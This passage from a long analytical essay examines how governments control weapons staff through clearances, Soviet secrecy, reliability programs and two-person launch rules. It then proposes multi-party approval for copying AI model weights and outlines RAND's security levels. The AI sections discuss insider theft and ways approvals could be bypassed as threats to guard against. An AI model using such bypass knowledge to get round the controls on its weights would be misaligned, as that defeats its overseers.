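The missile-guidance engineer would therefore make most of her case inside the executive branch. Executive Order 12968 entitles her to written reasons, the documents behind them, a lawyer at her own expense, a chance to reply and an appeal to a panel of at least three people. An agency head can withhold parts of this procedure by certifying that providing them would damage national security. Employees of contractors can usually get a hearing before an administrative judge as well.

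Whistleblowers have additional protection under President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19 (2012), which forbids officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a protected report of illegality, waste, abuse of authority or danger to the public. The report has to go to an authorized recipient, such as a supervisor or an inspector general. Congress later wrote similar protections into law and extended them to contractors' staff.

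If the engineer reported that test results had been faked and then lost her clearance, her agency's inspector general could investigate. If that failed, she could ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general from across the government, but under the directive the panel can only recommend a remedy to the head of her agency. The directive also does not cover a moral objection to a missile that works as intended.

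### Clearances revoked by presidential order since 2025

The Trump administration argues that *Egan* leaves courts almost no role. In March 2025 Trump ordered that Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, and several other prominent people lose their security clearances. Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reports that Zaid sued in May, calling the order "improper political retribution." In December Judge Amir Ali ruled for him and restored his clearance. The government told Ali it would comply while it appealed, according to Law360 Pulse's *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*.

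Trump used clearances against law firms as well. Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders* describes orders against firms that had investigated or sued him or had ties to the Democratic Party. One memo suspended clearances at Covington & Burling because the firm represented Jack Smith, a former special counsel. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey challenged the orders against them and won in the district courts. The Justice Department was ready to drop its appeal in March 2026 but then decided to continue it.

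The federal appeals court in Washington heard both disputes on 14 May. The government's lawyer told the judges that a president could revoke someone's clearance because of their race or religion, or because they refused to pay a $1 million bribe, and that no court could review the decision (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). The lawyer suggested that the remedies were impeachment, elections and new legislation.

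Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, argued that *Egan* doesn't cover his client because nobody had assessed him individually. Zaid had received no notice, interview or chance to appeal. Judge Neomi Rao replied that the substance of a revocation is "just not for" the courts. The court still seems to have been undecided on 19 November, when Paul Clement, who represents the four firms, discussed a possible Supreme Court appeal (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

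These cases concern lawyers, but an engineer whose complaint involves classified information may need a lawyer who is cleared to hear it. A president who can punish such lawyers at will can make them harder to find.

A ruling about dismissals gives intelligence staff somewhat more protection. Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* covers officers whom the government tried to fire because they had worked on diversity programs. The appeals court held in July 2026 that the agencies had to follow their own rules on reassignment and appeals, even when the order came from the top, but it did not give the officers a right to keep their jobs. *4th Circ. Keeps CIA Officers' Appeal Rights In DEI Firing Suit* (Varona, 2026) reports that all but one of the court's judges later voted against rehearing the case.

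If the government's argument prevails, a president could revoke the clearances of fifty engineers on the day they signed a joint refusal. If Zaid wins because he had no individual review, an agency could still try to revoke them by giving each engineer notice and citing a guideline such as personal conduct. But revoking every clearance would take all fifty engineers off the project. If they were hard to replace, officials would do better to revoke two or three clearances and let the other engineers decide whether to keep refusing.

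## Andrei Sakharov and the control of Soviet weapons scientists

Under Stalin, the secret police ran the Soviet bomb project, and its scientists had reason to fear prison or execution, whereas American officials could end a weapons scientist's career by revoking his clearance. Andrei Sakharov, one of the Soviet project's leading designers, nevertheless came to oppose nuclear tests while he was building the bombs. He told the country's leaders so and kept his post until 1968.

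### How Beria ran the bomb project

Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, took over the Soviet atomic project at the end of 1944, and after Hiroshima Stalin gave it priority over everything else. According to official figures cited by the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), more than 600,000 people were working on the project by 1951. Most mined uranium or built plants, and about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made nuclear material.

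Each nuclear plant had one of "Beria's representatives," an official who acted as a kind of deputy director and watched the staff. Colleagues also informed on one another. At a banquet in the late 1940s, one of these officials told Yulii Khariton, the scientific head of the weapons laboratory, that he received many letters about Khariton but believed none of them. The official may have meant to be kind, but Khariton now knew that people were denouncing him.

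Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, used stolen American designs and could not tell most of his staff where they came from. Scientists simply received tasks to solve, according to Hargittai. In 1948 the government set up two groups to study the hydrogen bomb. It gave one group intelligence from the spy Klaus Fuchs but withheld it from the other, which included Sakharov. But both groups knew they were working on a bomb, so this secrecy did not stop anyone from objecting to the bomb.

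Scientists could decline to join. Sakharov turned down two offers, in 1946 and 1947, and Holloway says that others refused too, though it would have been dangerous to explain why in public. Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist on the committee in charge of the project, was punished for leaving. In late 1945 he wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waves the baton but can't read the score. Kapitsa left the committee and later lost his post. He had to work at his country house, and Beria had all its furniture removed, according to Nuremberg.media's *Soviet Physicist Pyotr Kapitsa Arrested* (2021). He returned to normal work only after Beria's arrest in 1953.

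In his letter, Kapitsa complained about Beria's ignorance of physics. But Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country after Stalin, recalled in Time's *Troubles with Intellectuals* that Kapitsa had refused to work on military problems. Whatever his reasons for leaving, no one left with him and the project continued.

### Arzamas-16

In June 1948 the government assigned Sakharov, a 27-year-old researcher in Moscow, to the hydrogen bomb. This time "nobody bothered to ask my consent," he wrote in his memoirs, which *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb* on sakharov.space quotes at length. That autumn a secret police general invited him to join the Communist Party. Sakharov refused and told the general that he condemned the arrests of innocent people. He went unpunished, apparently because he was too useful. By that August he had already thought of the "layer cake," the design the Soviet Union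 used for its first hydrogen bomb.

In March 1950 Sakharov moved to Arzamas-16, a closed town and weapons laboratory about 500 kilometers from Moscow. Its scientists called it "the Installation." Barbed wire surrounded the town, and the staff had almost no contact with the outside world. Prisoners had built the plants, the roads and the scientists' houses. Until 1953 he lived close to their camp and saw them march past his windows every morning with guard dogs behind them.

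Leading scientists lived very well there. Sakharov had an enormous salary and half a comfortable cottage. After the first hydrogen bomb test in August 1953, he received a large cash prize, a car and a country house, and at 32 he became the youngest full member of the Academy of Sciences.

The party kept watch inside the laboratory, as its Chinese counterpart does in technology firms. In 1955, the head of the Installation's political department co-signed a report on Sakharov. In Stalin's time, a party group came to investigate the physicist Lev Altshuler, who had defended genetics against the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories Stalin supported. Khariton told Beria that the laboratory needed Altshuler. Beria asked whether Khariton really needed him, then left Altshuler alone.

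A scientist at Arzamas-16 who refused to work could lose a privileged life and might be sent to a prison camp like the one visible from the town. But the town also brought the country's best weapons physicists together, so they could find one another far more easily than Leo Szilard could find sympathizers at Los Alamos.

### The physics conference that never took place

Altshuler's case resembles a more famous story about Soviet physics as a whole. After Lysenko drove genetics out of Soviet biology in the summer of 1948, some philosophers and physicists wanted a similar campaign against relativity and quantum mechanics, which they considered contrary to Marxist materialism. Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics* describes plans for a 1949 conference of 600 physicists meant to reject both theories.

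Kurchatov is said to have warned Beria that without these theories there could be no bomb. According to Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, as relayed in a 1995 American Spectator review of the same title, Stalin then called off the conference planned for March 1949 and told Beria to "leave them in peace," adding, "We can always shoot them later."

The conference certainly never took place, but it is less clear why. Stalin's remark was private and reached historians by retelling. In one version Kurchatov warned Beria, and in another he warned Stalin himself. Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, describes such disputes as political games with fairly clear rules but no fixed outcome, so the physicists might have escaped a purge even if the conference had been held. Pechenkin (2024), in *Ideological Pressure on Science in the Soviet Union*, finds that the campaigns of those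 years did no great damage to research in physics or chemistry. *The nuclear shield in the ’thirty-year war’ of physicists against ignorant criticism* (1999), however, argues that physicists used their weapons work to save their science from the fate of biology.

Holloway has firmer evidence that Beria made such bargains, because Khariton himself told the story about Altshuler. Holloway also concludes that Beria protected his Jewish scientists only because they were useful.

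If the conference story is true, Stalin spared the physicists because he could not replace them, though nobody had organized or threatened a refusal. Kurchatov only had to explain what the bomb depended on. But this protection covered people building the bomb, and a physicist who stopped would presumably have lost it.

In December 1952 eleven leading physicists, including Sakharov, used the same argument in a joint letter to Beria, writing that relativity and quantum theory were the basis of atomic technology. The letter followed a philosopher's attack on "Reactionary Einsteinism" in the navy's newspaper. No purge followed. According to sakharov.space, this was because of the letter, but Stalin died less than three months later, so it is hard to know what he would have done.

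### The 1955 test and Nedelin's joke

In these years Sakharov did not object to the bomb. When Stalin died, Sakharov wrote to his wife calling him a great man and praising his "humanity," a letter that soon embarrassed him. He later explained that, after a devastating war, he had wanted to make the country strong enough to ensure peace. Holloway thinks moral doubts came later to Soviet scientists than to the Americans, partly because the United States had built and used the bomb first.

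On 22 November 1955 Sakharov and his colleagues tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb by dropping it from an aircraft. According to *Sakharov's turning point* (Wellerstein, 2014), they had designed it to explode with the force of 3 million tons of TNT but set it off at about half strength to limit fallout. The shock wave still killed two people. A soldier suffocated in a collapsed dugout 36 kilometers away, and a falling ceiling killed a girl in her home 55 kilometers away.

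At a banquet that evening, Sakharov proposed a toast to bombs that would always explode "over test sites and never over cities." Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the tests, answered with a dirty joke. An old man prays before an icon, asking God to guide him and make him hard. His wife tells him to pray only for hardness, because she can do the guiding herself.

Sakharov understood the joke as a warning that scientists should supply the weapon and leave its use to the party and the army. He wrote that he had already known this in the abstract, but feeling it was different, and the moment "completely altered my thinking." He did not consider himself personally responsible for the two deaths, but could not escape "a feeling of complicity."

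Kurchatov was also shaken. He returned to Moscow saying that such weapons could never be used, and then concentrated on controlled fusion, a possible source of energy. The two most prominent doubters knew each other well and understood the weapon completely, but neither asked colleagues to stop building it.

### Counting the victims of fallout

Sakharov's first public objection began as an official assignment. According to the American Institute of Physics' online exhibit *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Kurchatov asked him in 1957 to write against an American plan for a "clean" hydrogen bomb that would leave less fallout. In *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (1958), Sakharov then estimated how many people each test would harm.

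Every nuclear explosion, "clean" or not, releases neutrons that turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. Plants, animals and people absorb it along with ordinary carbon, and it decays over thousands of years. Sakharov used measurements of natural carbon-14 to calculate that a one-megaton explosion would eventually give each person a radiation dose of 0.00075 roentgens. He assumed a future population of 30 billion.

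He also assumed that there is no safe dose, so that harm is proportional to the total dose for all of humanity. About 2 percent of newborns had hereditary diseases, and scientists attributed about 5 percent of these to natural radiation of some 10 roentgens over a lifetime. This gave a risk per roentgen of

0.02 × 0.05 / 10 = 0.0001.

Sakharov tripled the risk to 0.0003 to include cancer and other effects. The number of victims per megaton is the dose times the population times the risk:

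0.00075 × 30,000,000,000 × 0.0003 = 6,750,

or 6,600 with Sakharov's rounding, spread over about 8,000 years. Radioactive strontium and cesium raised the total to about 10,000. Since countries had by his estimate already tested 50 megatons, he put the number of victims so far at 500,000, counting serious illnesses as well as deaths. He called testing a crime that nobody could punish, because it is impossible to prove that radiation caused any particular death.

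The estimate has held up well, partly because two errors cancel out. Von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, explains that Sakharov probably overestimated the future population but underestimated the risk of cancer. Extended to all 440 megatons that countries exploded in the atmosphere, his figure for carbon-14 gives about 3 million victims, while modern risk estimates give between 1.3 and 5.2 million. Both calculations assume that harm is proportional to dose, even at tiny doses. Nobody will be able to identify these cases among the far greater number from other causes.

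Khrushchev personally approved a popular version of the article for foreign readers. The Soviet Union had just announced a pause in its own tests, so Sakharov's figures were useful propaganda against the Americans. The article's publication is therefore weak evidence of how much open dissent the government would tolerate. The Soviet Union resumed testing that September, which Sakharov found "completely unacceptable." All three nuclear powers then paused testing in November.

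### The tests he failed to stop

On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of nuclear scientists that tests would resume. Sakharov handed him a note asking whether this would irreparably harm disarmament talks. At dinner afterwards Khrushchev rebuked him for half an hour or more, telling him to make bombs and leave politics to the specialists. Khrushchev said he would be a "jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. According to AIP, no other scientist openly objected.

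Sakharov obeyed, and under his direction Arzamas-16 built the most powerful bomb in history, which the Soviet Union tested that October. He reduced its planned force from 100 megatons to 50 to limit the harm. By his own method of calculation, the carbon-14 from the explosion would still result in about 330,000 victims. The government made him a Hero of Socialist Labor for the third time.

In 1962 the government planned to test two bombs of the same power, one designed at Arzamas-16 and the other at a second weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70. Sakharov thought the duplicate test would kill people for nothing and tried to stop it, but the minister in charge, Yefim Slavsky, would not cancel it. Sakharov then told Yevgeny Zababakhin, the head of Chelyabinsk-70, that he was willing to give up his own team's test.

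Chelyabinsk-70 tested its bomb on 25 September. It worked but was somewhat heavier than its rival, and officials scheduled the second test anyway. Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev directly to try to stop it, without success. Slavsky secretly moved the test forward by several hours so that Sakharov couldn't interfere, and it took place on 27 September. Sakharov put his face down on his desk and wept. He called it perhaps the most terrible lesson of his life: "you can't sit on two chairs at once."

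Sakharov had almost every personal advantage an objector could have, including the leader's telephone number, but he had no group supporting him. He believed that atmospheric tests were a crime, but wrote that "my views were not shared by my associates." Even if everyone at Arzamas-16 had agreed with him, the government would still have had a second laboratory with a working bomb of the same power, so the fifth condition for a veto, irreplaceable staff, would have been hard to meet.

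### The test ban of 1963

Sakharov had more success the following spring with a proposal from Viktor Adamsky, who worked under him. Talks on a complete test ban had stalled over how to check for underground explosions, so Adamsky wrote a memorandum to Khrushchev suggesting a ban only on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them more easily. Sakharov used his connections to get the idea to the leadership quickly. Khrushchev made the proposal on 2 July, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty on 5 August.

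Accounts differ on how much credit Sakharov deserves for the partial test ban. AIP says that he convinced the leadership to accept an American proposal. sakharov.space credits Adamsky with reviving the idea and notes that President Eisenhower had first suggested it years earlier. Sakharov was proud of his contribution, and probably helped most by getting the idea to Khrushchev when the Cuban missile crisis had made him willing to listen.

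The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but weapons work continued with underground tests. Sakharov stayed at the Installation, partly because he believed his presence might be "decisively important" in some future crisis.

### The 1968 essay and exile to Gorky

In 1968 Sakharov wrote an essay on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom, which argued that the Soviet and Western systems had to draw closer to avoid nuclear war. He sent it abroad, and the *New York Times* printed it in full. In July the authorities declared him politically unreliable and removed him from secret work, after 18 years at the Installation.

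Sakharov's removal had no visible effect on the arms race. Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union had about 40,000 nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s. Sakharov would probably have had the most leverage between 1948 and 1955, while he was working out the first hydrogen bombs, but he believed in the work then. By the time he opposed it, other designers had the same knowledge.

He remained free and began defending human rights, for which he received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. In January 1980 the government exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, after he criticized the invasion of Afghanistan. Mikhail Gorbachev let him return in 1986.

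### Why few weapons scientists joined him

Soviet scientists sometimes protested together. In October 1955, 297 of them, including Sakharov and other leading physicists from the bomb project, signed a letter asking the party to stop supporting Lysenko. Khrushchev was furious but did not punish them. In 1964 Sakharov and three other nuclear physicists spoke against electing one of Lysenko's protégés to the Academy, and the members rejected the candidate. Lysenko said loudly that people like Sakharov belonged in prison.

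These physicists could find one another and were willing to take risks, but they used their influence to defend science. Kurchatov and other leading scientists warned the leadership in March 1954 that nuclear war could end all life on Earth, but they kept working on the bomb. Possible explanations include fear and the belief, which Sakharov never fully renounced, that the world was safer if more than one country had the bomb.

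Sakharov may also have underestimated how many colleagues shared his worries about fallout. Adamsky, a subordinate in his own laboratory, proposed the partial ban only months after Sakharov had campaigned alone against the duplicate test. If others kept similar doubts to themselves, this was a case of pluralistic ignorance.

A more favorable reading is that building bombs made Sakharov's dissent possible. He wrote that as a scientist outside the party he was free of its discipline, and that his position "enabled me to know and see a great deal." Holloway says his honors gave him "a kind of protection." Yuri Orlov, a physicist and human rights campaigner with far fewer honors, was sentenced to seven years in a labor camp in 1978, while Sakharov was still living in Moscow. Foreign readers also had good reason to take Sakharov's 1968 essay seriously because he had helped design the hydrogen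 bomb.

But Sakharov had earned this protection by building the weapons, and he could not share it with his staff. A junior designer at Arzamas-16 who considered refusing could see that even Sakharov had failed to stop one unnecessary test.

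## Two-person rules and reliability programs for nuclear weapons staff

The people who guard, repair and launch finished nuclear weapons could do great harm in minutes by stealing a warhead, damaging one or firing a missile without orders. The United States therefore adds two safeguards to the ordinary clearance. Reliability programs repeatedly check whether these people are fit for the work, and the two-person rule requires at least two authorized people to act together on any sensitive task. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2019) treats both as administrative procedures that supplement the locks in the weapons and the guards around them.

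### The Personnel Reliability Program and the Human Reliability Program

The Defense Department started its Personnel Reliability Program in the early 1960s. An Air Force officer joining a missile launch crew needs a clearance, a medical evaluation, a check of her personnel file and an interview with her new commander, who decides whether to certify her. According to ClearanceJobs, everyone selected for the program is also subject to drug testing, and people in certain command-and-control posts may face random polygraph tests. The officer's commander and colleagues watch her for signs of trouble for as long as she holds the post.

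GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) lists nine requirements for staff in the reliability program, including the character to do the job, which covers "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons." The guidelines for an ordinary clearance contain no such test. An officer who came to believe that using nuclear weapons would be wrong could therefore lose her post while keeping her clearance, at least under the written guidelines.

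The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program covers people at its laboratories and plants who have access to nuclear explosives or to the most sensitive quantities of bomb material. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004), or 10 CFR Part 712, sets out the rules. A technician who assembles warheads, for example, needs the department's "Q" clearance and a new certification every year. For each certification, her supervisor reviews her behavior, a doctor and a psychologist examine her, and a security specialist rereads her file. She also takes random drug and alcohol tests. She may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before scheduled work on a nuclear explosive, and after five days of sick leave she must see the program's medical staff before she returns to normal duties. Any doubt counts against her, as it does with an ordinary clearance.

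The technician must report any behavior by a certified colleague that could indicate a reliability problem, and any such problem of her own. If her supervisor reasonably believes that she is unreliable, he must take her off these duties at once and bar her from the areas that hold bomb material. The removal is temporary and is not in itself a reason to cut her pay. The site's manager can then reinstate her, keep her off the work until she meets a condition such as completing treatment, or revoke her certification. If he revokes it, he must give her written reasons and explain how she can seek a review.

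The regulation defines reliability as the "ability to adhere to security and safety rules and regulations." Its warning signs include drug use, suicidal tendencies and recurring money problems, as well as failure to comply with work directives and "any unusual conduct." It aims to prevent damage that includes "an interruption of nuclear explosive operations" that significantly affects national security. If a technician refused on moral grounds to assemble a new warhead, her supervisor could treat the refusal itself as evidence that she was unreliable.

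### What the removal figures show

*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) collects the Defense Department's annual figures on how many people it decertified, or removed from its reliability program for nuclear weapons staff.

| Year | People in the program | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
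| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of the removals over the whole period. Abrams attributes most of the decline in the 1980s to drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Another 15 percent of removals, about 10,000 people, were for poor attitude or lack of motivation. Some of these people may have had moral doubts about the weapons, but the figures don't count them separately.

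A removal rate can't show how many unreliable people the program missed. About 1,000 people were in the program at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. In 1989, a Marine guard there killed himself, and that July a technician on a missile submarine murdered an elderly couple. Six months later, a technician on another submarine shot three people dead and then killed himself. All three men were certified, and recent reviews had found no problems.

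Colleagues had noticed that the guard talked about suicide and that the second technician drank heavily, carried an unauthorized handgun and said he would have no problem killing anyone. But GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) reports that nobody told supervisors. A Pentagon official told GAO that reports from colleagues rarely alerted supervisors to potential problems. The Defense Department was revising its rules at the time so that a failure to report could cast doubt on a person's own reliability.

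A scandal in 2014 suggested that colleagues still kept one another's secrets. While investigating drug use among launch officers, the Air Force discovered that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on tests of how to operate their missiles. An early count put suspensions at 34 (Common Dreams, 2014), but the number later passed 90, about half of the base's launch officers. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James concluded that most could have passed honestly and had cheated mainly to get perfect scores, which they thought their careers depended on.

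Dozens of certified officers had therefore broken the rules together, or known about it, without the reliability program catching them. This might give some hope to someone organizing a refusal, but she would be asking colleagues to keep a much more dangerous secret without the incentive of better test scores.

After the scandal, Pentagon reviews found that the Personnel Reliability Program had become so burdensome that units were concentrating on passing inspections. The department simplified the rules, and the Air Force moved its security guards to a separate program. By the end of 2016, 10,603 people remained in the Personnel Reliability Program and 36,464 were in the guards' program.

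The Air Force also reconsidered 3,167 guards whom it had earlier removed or turned away, and found that 2,628 of them, about five out of six, could now qualify. Some had presumably recovered from an illness or injury, but the service was also short of guards. An employer that can readmit most of the people it once rejected can call on them if others refuse to work. In wartime the Air Force might not need to certify the replacements, since the rules Abrams studied described the program as a peacetime one that might be impractical in war.

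### How two officers launch a missile

The Minuteman III is the American land-based intercontinental nuclear missile. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a squadron has 50 of these missiles and five launch crews of two officers each. When the president orders a launch, a command center sends the crews a coded message of about 150 characters. Each crew compares its codes with those on a card from a locked safe, enters the number of the strike plan and unlocks the missiles. At the set time, the two officers turn their keys together.

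According to the National Park Service, the switches at Delta One, a former launch center that is now a museum, are 12 feet apart so that one person can't turn both keys. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Deep underground, missileers watch over America's nuclear weapons*, a reporter and a photographer tried the controls at a training site and needed all four hands and more than one attempt to turn them at the same time.

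Even then, the crew has cast only one "launch vote." A second vote must come from another crew or an airborne command center, so two officers who both became mentally unstable could not start a war on their own. Rowan (2015) notes in *A Perfect Record* that no country has ever had an unauthorized launch.

Locks on the missiles are meant to provide further protection by requiring a code that crews must get from outside. But Blair (2015), a former launch officer, claims that until 1977 the code was eight zeros and that every crew knew it. The Air Force denies this. If Blair is right, the main obstacles to an unauthorized launch in those years were the two-person rule, the second vote and the character of the officers.

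### How many refusals would block an order

The same voting system makes an authorized order hard to block. Any two crews are enough, so if three of the five refuse, the other two can still fire all 50 missiles. Four crews have to refuse. If each crew refuses with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least four do so is

P(blocked) = *q*<sup>5</sup> + 5*q*<sup>4</sup>(1 − *q*).

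With *q* = 0.3, this gives 3.1 percent. But each crew has two officers, and either can stop it from voting by not turning a key. If each officer refuses with probability 0.3, a crew fails to vote with probability 1 − 0.7<sup>2</sup> = 0.51, and the chance of blocking the order rises to 20 percent.

| Chance of refusal | Order blocked if each crew decides as one | Order blocked if each officer decides alone |
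|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.003% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 3% | 20% |
| 50% | 19% | 63% |

Knight-Boyle points out that a launch could go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused. This requires the six to make up three complete crews, which would happen only one time in 21 if the refusers were scattered at random. Four refusers in four different crews would be enough to block the order. The two-person rule lets each officer veto a launch by her own crew, but the voting system lets other crews launch without her.

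The chance that an officer would refuse a launch order is probably far below 30 percent. Commanders have already interviewed the officers and removed those with the wrong attitude. According to *Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016), launch officers trained for two or three months at Vandenberg in California and for another month or two at their own base, and rehearsed their tasks in simulators. A crew that has turned the keys many times in practice may turn them on a real order before either officer has thought about the difference. Chatham House, a London research institute, warns that unquestioning obedience to procedure can suppress people's judgment in a crisis.

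The officers also would not decide independently. Two people in the same capsule are likely to influence each other, and if partners always agree, the share of orders blocked falls from 20 percent back to 3 percent. Shared doubts about an order would raise that share. Suppose that half of all orders look legitimate and nobody refuses them, while the other half look so suspicious that each officer refuses with probability 0.6. The average refusal rate is still 30 percent, but officers would block 82 percent of the suspicious orders, or 41 percent of all orders.

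But launch officers have almost nothing to base such a suspicion on. The coded message doesn't explain why the president has given the order or whether the United States is under attack. Knight-Boyle reports that military law requires officers to disobey an illegal order but lets them presume that an order from the proper authority is legal. Disobeying a lawful order can bring up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. Minuteman missiles can launch within two minutes of an order, which leaves no time to consult other crews.

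Even if every officer in a squadron refused to launch its missiles, the military might still launch them by sending the command from an aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Conducts Unarmed ICBM Launch as Trump Ponders Nuclear Tests* describes a test in which a Navy aircraft gave a Minuteman its launch command. Submarines carry other missiles, and launching from one reportedly takes four people. If each independently refused with probability 0.3, they would block the launch 76 percent of the time, but only on that submarine.

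Senior officers know much more. If a president called a command center without warning and asked for a nuclear strike, the officer in charge there could ask why and bring in other officials. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that the right response would be "we need more information." He thinks it implausible that these officers would carry out an illegal order. But in a real attack the president might have less than ten minutes to decide, and in a war it would be easier to find a legal argument for a strike.

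Officials have sometimes tried to add their own checks. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was so worried about President Nixon's behavior that he told officers to get approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a launch order. The officers would not have been legally bound to follow that instruction, because only the president has the authority to order a launch.

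### Harold Hering's question

Major Harold Hering had flown rescue missions in Vietnam and was training as a Minuteman launch officer in 1973, during the Watergate scandal. He asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course. He appealed, but a board recommended his discharge for failing to show the leadership expected of an officer. He left the service and became a truck driver.

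The Air Force argued that a launch officer had no need to know whether an order was lawful. It had a serious reason, since an enemy might be tempted to attack if American crews would wait for an explanation before firing back. The Air Force could also reasonably say that people with more information than a major in an underground capsule should check the president's judgment.

But Hering had not refused an order, and he said he would carry out a lawful one. By removing him, the Air Force lost an experienced officer who had asked what would happen if the check at the top failed. Other trainees could conclude that it was safer not to ask. This is one way selection lowers the refusal rate, and it also removes the kind of person who might speak up first.

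### Vasily Arkhipov on submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, its batteries were low, and its crew was out of touch with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have broken out and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. According to Orlov, Savitsky calmed down after talking with the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and with Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade. B-59 then surfaced.

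Orlov remembered Arkhipov and another officer calming the captain, Savitsky, and described no vote. His account doesn't support the popular version, in which all three officers had to agree to fire and Arkhipov cast the only vote against. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky ever gave the order, and accounts differ on whether he could have used the torpedo without permission from Moscow. Arkhipov himself later said the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired near it. He probably helped to prevent a disaster, but it is not certain how close B-59 came to firing or what rule, if any, gave him a veto.

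If Orlov is broadly right, Arkhipov was in a much better position to object than an American launch officer. He could see and hear what the captain did, held a senior post in the brigade, and did not depend on the captain for his career. Having served on the submarine K-19 during a deadly reactor accident the year before also helped him argue. But he restrained a captain who was about to act without orders, which is what a two-person rule is for. He did not defy an order from Moscow, so his case is little evidence that such a rule would stop a country's leaders.

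### Multi-party approval for AI systems

An AI company could apply the two-person rule to its most dangerous operations, such as copying a model's weights or removing its safeguards. Suppose the company's computers would copy the weights only after two of five designated approvers agreed. A thief on the staff would then need two accomplices, or one if he were an approver. Dumas (2001), writing about nuclear forces, cautions that giving a task to a group does not by itself protect against error, illness or malice. For example, the approvers might click "yes" out of habit.

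A chief executive who wanted the weights for an improper purpose would find it much easier to get them, because she would need only two of the five approvers to agree. The company could require more approvals, but that would also block more legitimate requests. The table is calculated on the assumption that each approver independently refuses an improper request 30 percent of the time, and is absent or wrongly refuses a proper one 5 percent of the time.

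| Approvals needed | Improper requests blocked | Proper requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 47% | 2% |
| 5 of 5 | 83% | 23% |

Even the strictest rule would not constrain a chief executive who could choose the approvers, because she could replace anyone who refused and ask again. For the rule to work as a check on her, someone she doesn't control, such as a regulator or an independent board committee, would have to appoint at least some of the approvers.

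Before approving a request to copy a file, approvers would also need to know who will use the copy, for what purpose and with which safeguards. Like a launch officer comparing codes, an approver who sees only that an authorized manager wants to copy the file to a certain server can confirm who gave the order but can't judge whether it is proper.

Finally, a refusal would have to be safe for the approver and binding on the company. The Energy Department's rule that temporary removal is not grounds for cutting someone's pay is a modest precedent. An approver would need stronger protection, including a fixed term and a ban on dismissing her for her decisions. Engineers would also have to block any technical means of bypassing her, since her veto would have no effect if an administrator could copy the weights without her approval.

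These conditions have drawbacks. Each approver who knows a secret purpose could leak it, and an outsider might block a request for selfish or political reasons. Delay could be dangerous if the company needed to move a model quickly to protect it from an attack. The company could reduce that danger by requiring several people to approve a risky step but letting any one of them pause a system.

Five protected approvers could stop an improper copy without organizing hundreds of colleagues or asking anyone to resign. But they could stop only steps that need their approval. Building a harmful system consists mostly of ordinary tasks, such as writing code and preparing data, and a company that sent every task to five approvers would get very little done.

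## Vetting and secrecy inside AI companies

An AI company has to decide which of its staff may work with a model before it can choose five people to approve copying it. Most AI research is unclassified, so the company usually decides without a federal background investigation. Some companies used to let researchers see much of one another's work, as a university department might. Security specialists want far stricter rules, and the companies have begun to adopt some of them.

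### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. They proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker a company could probably keep from stealing a model's weights.

| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
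| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

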